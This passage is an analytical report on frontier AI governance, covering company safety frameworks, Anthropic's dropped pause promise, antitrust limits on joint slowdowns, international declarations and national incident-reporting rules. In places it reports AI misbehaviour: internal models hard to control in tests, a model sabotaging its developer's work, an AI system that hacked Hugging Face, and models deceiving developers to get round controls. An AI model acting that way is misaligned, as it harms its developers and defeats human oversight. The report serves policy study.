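| Anthropic | It explains the risks and its safeguards in a public report, and promises to delay only in certain circumstances | The chief executive and a safety officer, with the board and a separate trust in some cases | It does not promise to delay |
| OpenAI | At the "High" level, safeguards before release; at the "Critical" level, safeguards during development too | Senior leaders, who can overrule an internal safety group | It may relax its safeguards, but must say so publicly |
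| Google DeepMind | An internal review of the argument that the model is safe, before release | Internal governance bodies | It may follow its own rules less closely |

None of the three frameworks gives an outsider the power to stop a release, and all of them let the company take competitors' actions into account. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the safety group. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

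The definition of a threshold can also change. In the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the threshold for automating research if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July, the threshold was crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. That choice is defensible, but Anthropic was redefining a threshold that applies to its own models.

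### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy went further, requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The rewritten policy of 24 February 2026 removed the general promise to pause.

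Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". Because of this problem, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself.

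The promise to delay now applies in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has built or will soon build a model that crosses the threshold for automating research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
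- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If Anthropic were two months ahead of a competitor with weak safeguards, its policy would not require a delay, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not every competitor would be careful. Yet the pressure to hurry is greatest in this situation, as in the game with two companies. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but nobody could prove that it hadn't considered a pause. The conditions also depend on what competitors are doing in secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

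Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. One critic, in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In a post of the same name on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the author accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that.

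Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and published its reasons. But a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed its promise because it expected such a disadvantage. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

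The change also shows how little the Seoul commitment requires. In Seoul, Anthropic promised not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, regardless of what other companies did. Under its new policy, whether it delays depends on what they do. Anthropic can argue that the Seoul text allowed it to change its approach if it explained the change publicly, which it did, and no one is responsible for judging whether that argument is good enough.

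Some parts of the new policy are easier to check than the old promise. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and disclose where it has removed information. If a report covers models above the research threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must show every section to at least one outside reviewer, though different reviewers may see different sections. It can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with its trust's approval, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They cannot have a financial interest in the company. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

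Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the research threshold, a judgement based mainly on the progress it expected from future models. Its later decision to put off pre-training until at least January shows that a company can delay without having firmly promised to. But a fixed delay costs much less than a pause with no end date, which the old policy could have required.

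### Models that companies keep to themselves

Many safety checks happen shortly before a release, but a model can be dangerous while only its developer uses it. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

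OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The report does not establish how many employees are worried, and outsiders cannot test the models. But employees see evidence that outsiders don't, and they have been right before. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before one of its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

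Anthropic is right that withholding a model from customers solves only part of the problem. This prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still sabotage its developer's work or help build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models. By then, staff may have been using the model for weeks. The index recommends that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use begins. This seems a better rule for both companies, since a later analysis cannot prevent an accident that happens in the meantime.

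### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If no company wants to stop alone, they could all stop together. The index notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of a pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But every offer depends on other companies, including ones in China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None defines what would start the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

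Competition law is a further obstacle. If three companies that plan to release better models in March agree to wait until September, customers have to use the older models for another six months, and no company has to cut its prices to compete with a rival's new model. This is much like a cartel agreeing to limit supply, even if the companies are only worried about safety.

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this because the law is based on the assumption that competition itself serves the public. Companies can still do much together, such as warning each other about security flaws or developing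 shared tests. Each can also delay its own model on its own, but agreeing with competitors to delay risks breaking the law.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement. Similar speeches alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because several people can independently reach the same conclusion about a danger. An offer to slow down if a competitor does the same is legally riskier because it invites the competitor to accept, but a company that wanted to be careful without falling behind would also make that offer.

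Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver to remove this risk. The main argument for it is that official guidance covers only what the government will do. Private customers can still sue, and in American antitrust cases they can recover three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision.

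Opponents worry that companies would use the waiver for more than safety. Executives allowed to discuss when to release a model could easily go on to discuss its price, and a shared pause would protect the companies already in the lead. Altman has said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers show that the objection is respectable but not how common it is.

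The two camps may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and warnings about security flaws, which do not limit what anyone sells. A joint pause would limit what companies sell, so they would have good reason to want legal protection before agreeing to one. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a government official to approve each agreement and attend the meetings, banning any discussion of prices, and setting an end date. An American exemption could not override European competition law or make a Chinese developer join the pause.

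## Whether governments accept common rules

Companies that want a rule to bind their foreign competitors need several governments to agree on it. Governments have signed many declarations on AI since 2023, and six of the most prominent appear below. Most governments accept that advanced AI should be safe and stay under human control, but far fewer have promised specific actions. The United States and China both signed only two of the six, and neither contains a specific duty.

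| Text | Who signed | Notable absentees | Most concrete content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None of the leading AI powers | An intention to identify shared risks and develop policies suited to them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, including the US, and the EU | China | An intention to work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
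| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US, UK | General principles |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China, and two organisations | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary initiatives |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | A call for mandatory tests before release |
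| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies | US, China, Google, Meta, xAI | Promises to publish test findings and to build ways of shutting models down |

### Does wider support mean weaker content?

The New Delhi declaration has the most signatories but requires the least of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. The nine countries that signed in Paris nine months later promised more.

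Simple arithmetic gives one reason. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a particular clause, and a single objection is enough to remove it. If governments decide independently, the clause survives with probability

0.98^9 ≈ 83% among nine countries, or 0.98^86 ≈ 18% among 86.

Governments influence one another, and many sign texts that they did not help to write. A text can also have few signatories because the governments that wrote it made it demanding and accepted that others would stay out.

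The September call is a partial exception, because its demands are in some ways stronger than the November declaration's even though it had more than twice as many countries. In the text, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. A day later the list had grown to 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the signatories were mainly asking companies and the UN to act. No company had to sign, and a government could sign without promising to introduce legislation.

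A missing signature is also poor evidence of a government's views. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that countries missing from the September list did not necessarily oppose its principles. France was not on the list at its launch, but two days later its foreign minister urged the Security Council to support common rules. In November, France hosted the Paris meeting.

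In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration for nearly opposite reasons. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. A spokesman for the British prime minister complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. A weaker declaration might have won over the Americans but would have given the British another reason to refuse.

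Agreements among many countries can be strict in other fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and lets international inspectors into chemical plants. It covers a narrow subject, and inspectors can look for particular substances. The EU's AI Act binds 27 countries because they had already given the EU the power to make laws for them. A declaration lacks both advantages if it covers every risk from frontier AI and nobody has the power to enforce it.

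The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is closer to a treaty of this kind. The US, the UK and the EU all signed it, and it binds the states that ratify it. To reach agreement, negotiators exempted national security and let each state choose how to apply the convention's principles to private companies.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November that produced the most detailed of these texts. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that around 50 people joined the discussions by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, although his government did not sign.

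The list of signatories changed within a day, which explains why news reports give different numbers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine of each:

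- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. The copies of the declaration also differ slightly in wording. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the copy in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

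It has three parts, on common evaluation, accountability and the sharing of information about incidents. The verbs show how firm each promise is.

| Subject | What the signatories accept | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | They "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Whether comparable results appear in a public repository |
| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" for models they control, including during training | Little, without access to the company's systems |
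| Outside testing | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Whether any tests took place, but hardly whether there were enough |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policymakers "recognize the need" for clear law | Whether a country changes its law |
| Incident reporting | They "recognize the value" of aligning their systems | Whether two countries adopt the same categories |
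| Whistleblowers | Policymakers "commit to offer" confidential channels | Whether the channels exist |

The promise to publish findings could be the most useful, because current safety test reports are so hard to compare, but the signatories decide what is too sensitive to publish. The third part begins with a commitment to share information and early warnings, yet on incidents the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

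They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise requires nothing new in a country whose authorities have set no standard for frontier models. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, and Mistral cannot switch off a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer. The text acknowledges the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but does not forbid developers to publish models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

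The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Ministers had said in Seoul, two and a half years earlier, that they intended to work on such limits. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Nichols (2026) adds that it is unclear how the commitments will be enforced.

Who did not sign the Paris declaration matters at least as much as its wording. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The US government did not sign, but three large American companies did, so the declaration covers some of that computing power. Google, Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, did not sign, although all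 three had signed the White House accord in September. That accord left enforcement to the companies, while the Paris declaration at least refers to oversight by national authorities.

A French-led declaration on protecting children from AI had much wider support. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed it on 10 November. It was probably easier to sign because its subject is narrower and less contentious than frontier AI in general.

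### The United States

The US government wants early access to powerful AI models, but companies can choose whether to provide it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

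Its supporters can argue that agencies will learn about security threats without delaying useful products, and that companies will share more if they do not fear a veto. Although the order provides for access to models, Tanner and colleagues point out that it does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST has only a consultative role. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, has separate agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and it is unclear whether these will be linked to the order's access arrangement.

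The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, where companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing flaws. This part does not depend on agreement about extreme risks, because a hospital needs to patch its software whether or not superintelligence is near.

The government can still constrain developers under a voluntary framework. A presidential memorandum of 5 June orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Tanner and colleagues also mention that the government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which made some foreign partners worry about their future access to American AI.

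The United States does sign international texts that promote its aims. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries issued a statement in favour of AI-led growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Joining the initiative evidently does not stop governments from backing mandatory rules, since the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined at that summit and their leaders signed the call for mandatory testing three months later.

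#### State laws and a federal override

Some states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
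- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The last category includes incidents that harmed no one, so officials can learn from near misses. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state, but they must alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

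New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. California's deadline for the same incident could fall nearly two weeks later, and the EU's code of practice sets its own deadlines. Different definitions do more damage than different deadlines, which are mainly a nuisance, because nobody can add up incidents that each state counts differently. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated on what counts as an incident.

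Opponents of state laws want Congress to replace them with one national rule, or at least to stop states from making their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override many of them. The order did not repeal any state laws, because overriding them takes Congress or a court.

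A national rule would spare companies from following many different laws. Whether it would make AI safer depends on what it contains. Officials everywhere would learn more if Congress adopted California's reporting duties nationwide, but less if it blocked state laws without replacing them.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU expects people to use AI more readily if the law makes it trustworthy. At the UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Commission official Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. European leaders also want less bureaucracy. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to reduce it so that Europe would not fall behind the US and China. The EU later delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties without dropping them, which fits both aims.

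Britain refused to sign in Paris in 2025 but signed there in 2026. The second text is more specific about testing and security, so the change is consistent with the reasons Britain gave for refusing. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese report on the Security Council's September 2026 meeting, summarises Foreign Secretary Miliband's speech there. He said that governments must ensure AI's safety and companies' transparency, and that only proper regulation would let countries enjoy the technology's full benefits. Vance had argued almost the reverse, that regulation could destroy those benefits.

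### China

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on AI governance and give development and safety equal weight. China signed the general texts agreed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but neither of the more specific declarations of autumn 2026.

China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap", and contrasts it with an exclusive club of rich states. A government with few engineers and little computing power may find this more attractive than a declaration on frontier models, which it is unlikely to build.

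Policy experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were sceptical of the organisation. They saw few senior signatories, no Western countries and few African ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. The lack of commitments is a fair criticism, and it applies equally to the New Delhi declaration, though such experts come largely from Western policy circles. The experts also thought China had done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

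Some AI rules are already binding in China. On 14 September the authorities also released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the list of risks and recommends technical and administrative responses, according to Zhang (2026), *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, in the state-run *Global Times*. The experts noted that Chinese AI law uses the same three risk categories as the international safety reports: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials will take catastrophic risks seriously before they see evidence of human-level AI. A shared list of risks would make it easier to write a common incident form, but would not determine who receives the reports.

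### The UN Dialogue: skills first or safety first?

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society groups, and 170 states took part, according to *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote the article with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora.

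The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, so many governments have more immediate problems than the risk that a developer loses control of a model.

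A ranking records only the order of people's priorities, so a government that puts capacity first may still support safety rules and put safety a close second. The two also overlap, because a country cannot enforce a testing rule if it has nobody who can read a test report, and it has little reason to trust a standard that foreign experts wrote without its involvement. Where money is short, though, a ministry may have to choose between a computing centre and a testing team.

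Finlay and Bogantes Zamora try to serve both aims. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also propose several steps that the UN could take without waiting for a treaty:

- Give the UN's scientific panel a formal way to feed its evidence into the Dialogue's negotiations.
- Write a common baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD's principles, the Seoul commitments, and ISO and NIST standards.
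- Set up a fund so that poorer governments and groups can afford to attend, as the IPCC has for climate science.
- Let a few countries test together whether their different rules can work across borders, as financial regulators already do.

The fund looks easiest to defend because it helps whichever rules countries later choose. The baseline would be harder to defend because the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and the OECD's principles contain none, so combining the texts would not produce a limit. Somebody would have to write one, and governments that agree on the existing texts might well disagree about what it should be.

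The Dialogue may also run out of time. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council discussed AI and international security on 23 September 2026, with France in the chair. The guest speakers included Bengio, Altman and Amodei. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman called for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks, and for secure channels to warn governments about new threats.

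Altman also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep those systems aligned, monitored and safe. That standard is stricter than OpenAI's framework, which allows an exception when competitors are less careful, so his speech cannot replace a common rule.

Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation, including narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify what others are doing. A narrow ban would be easy to sign, since nearly every country has already joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons. But that convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. Verification is harder to agree on, but probably more valuable.

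The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that rapid progress in frontier AI could not be a reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the US rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance. The heads of two leading American developers were therefore asking for international standards that their own government did not want.

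Russia took a third position. Its representative said that keeping AI under human control comes first, but that each state should decide its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus. Under the UN's usual practice, consensus would let any one government block a text. Limiting the dialogue to governments would give companies no formal say, whereas in Paris they signed alongside heads of government.

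#### Have the declarations achieved anything?

AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects on society, published a report in November. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which relies on the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri*, says the researchers found that summit declarations have no legal force and do not affect norms. They also criticised the US and China for treating AI as a contest they must win, and thought that rules could work only if the two countries cooperated.

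The summit declarations have no legal force, but they have had some effect. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there. Similar institutes elsewhere later formed the network that published the first agreed guidance on automated testing in July 2026. The company commitments made at Seoul led several developers to publish safety frameworks. None of this forces a developer to stop, but it gives governments people and methods they did not have in 2023. The declarations seem to have worked best when they created a body with a specific task.

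### What countries have at home

An international agreement also needs national offices that can carry it out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, examined how ready 24 countries were. It scored each country on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, checking whether companies comply, and accountability. On each of three indicators, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements. These indicators covered reporting incidents and sharing near misses; controlling how companies deploy AI; and data, supply chains and open-source models.

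The report's authors are largely Chinese. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing, and the contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and ZTE. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the three leaders, works at Cambridge, and experts from the British Standards Institution and the French group SaferAI also contributed. The authors chose which indicators to use, and a different choice could make a country with many official bodies look less ready. But the finding about incident reports reflects badly on most countries in the sample, and it is consistent with the gaps that the Paris signatories promised to work on.

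Relying on public information could make a country with a confidential reporting system appear to have none. The 24 countries are also not a random sample, and Qiao and colleagues warn against treating the results as a ranking.

The shortage is more serious when incidents cross borders. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, or seven at most, have stable arrangements. This means that both countries have them in at most 21 of the 276 possible pairs, or about 8%. If a model developed in one country damages a power grid in another, the second country may have nobody to call, or may not recognise a warning.

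The countries also need a shared definition of an incident. Qiao and colleagues define one as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, disruption, property loss or a violation of rights, and treat near misses separately. California counts some deception by a model even if it harms nobody. If a deceptive model tried to evade its developer's controls and failed, California would want a report, while a country using Qiao and colleagues' definition could leave the event out of its statistics.

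Links between some countries matter much more than others, because a few countries host most frontier developers. A reporting channel between the US and China could matter more than dozens between countries that only use the models. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.
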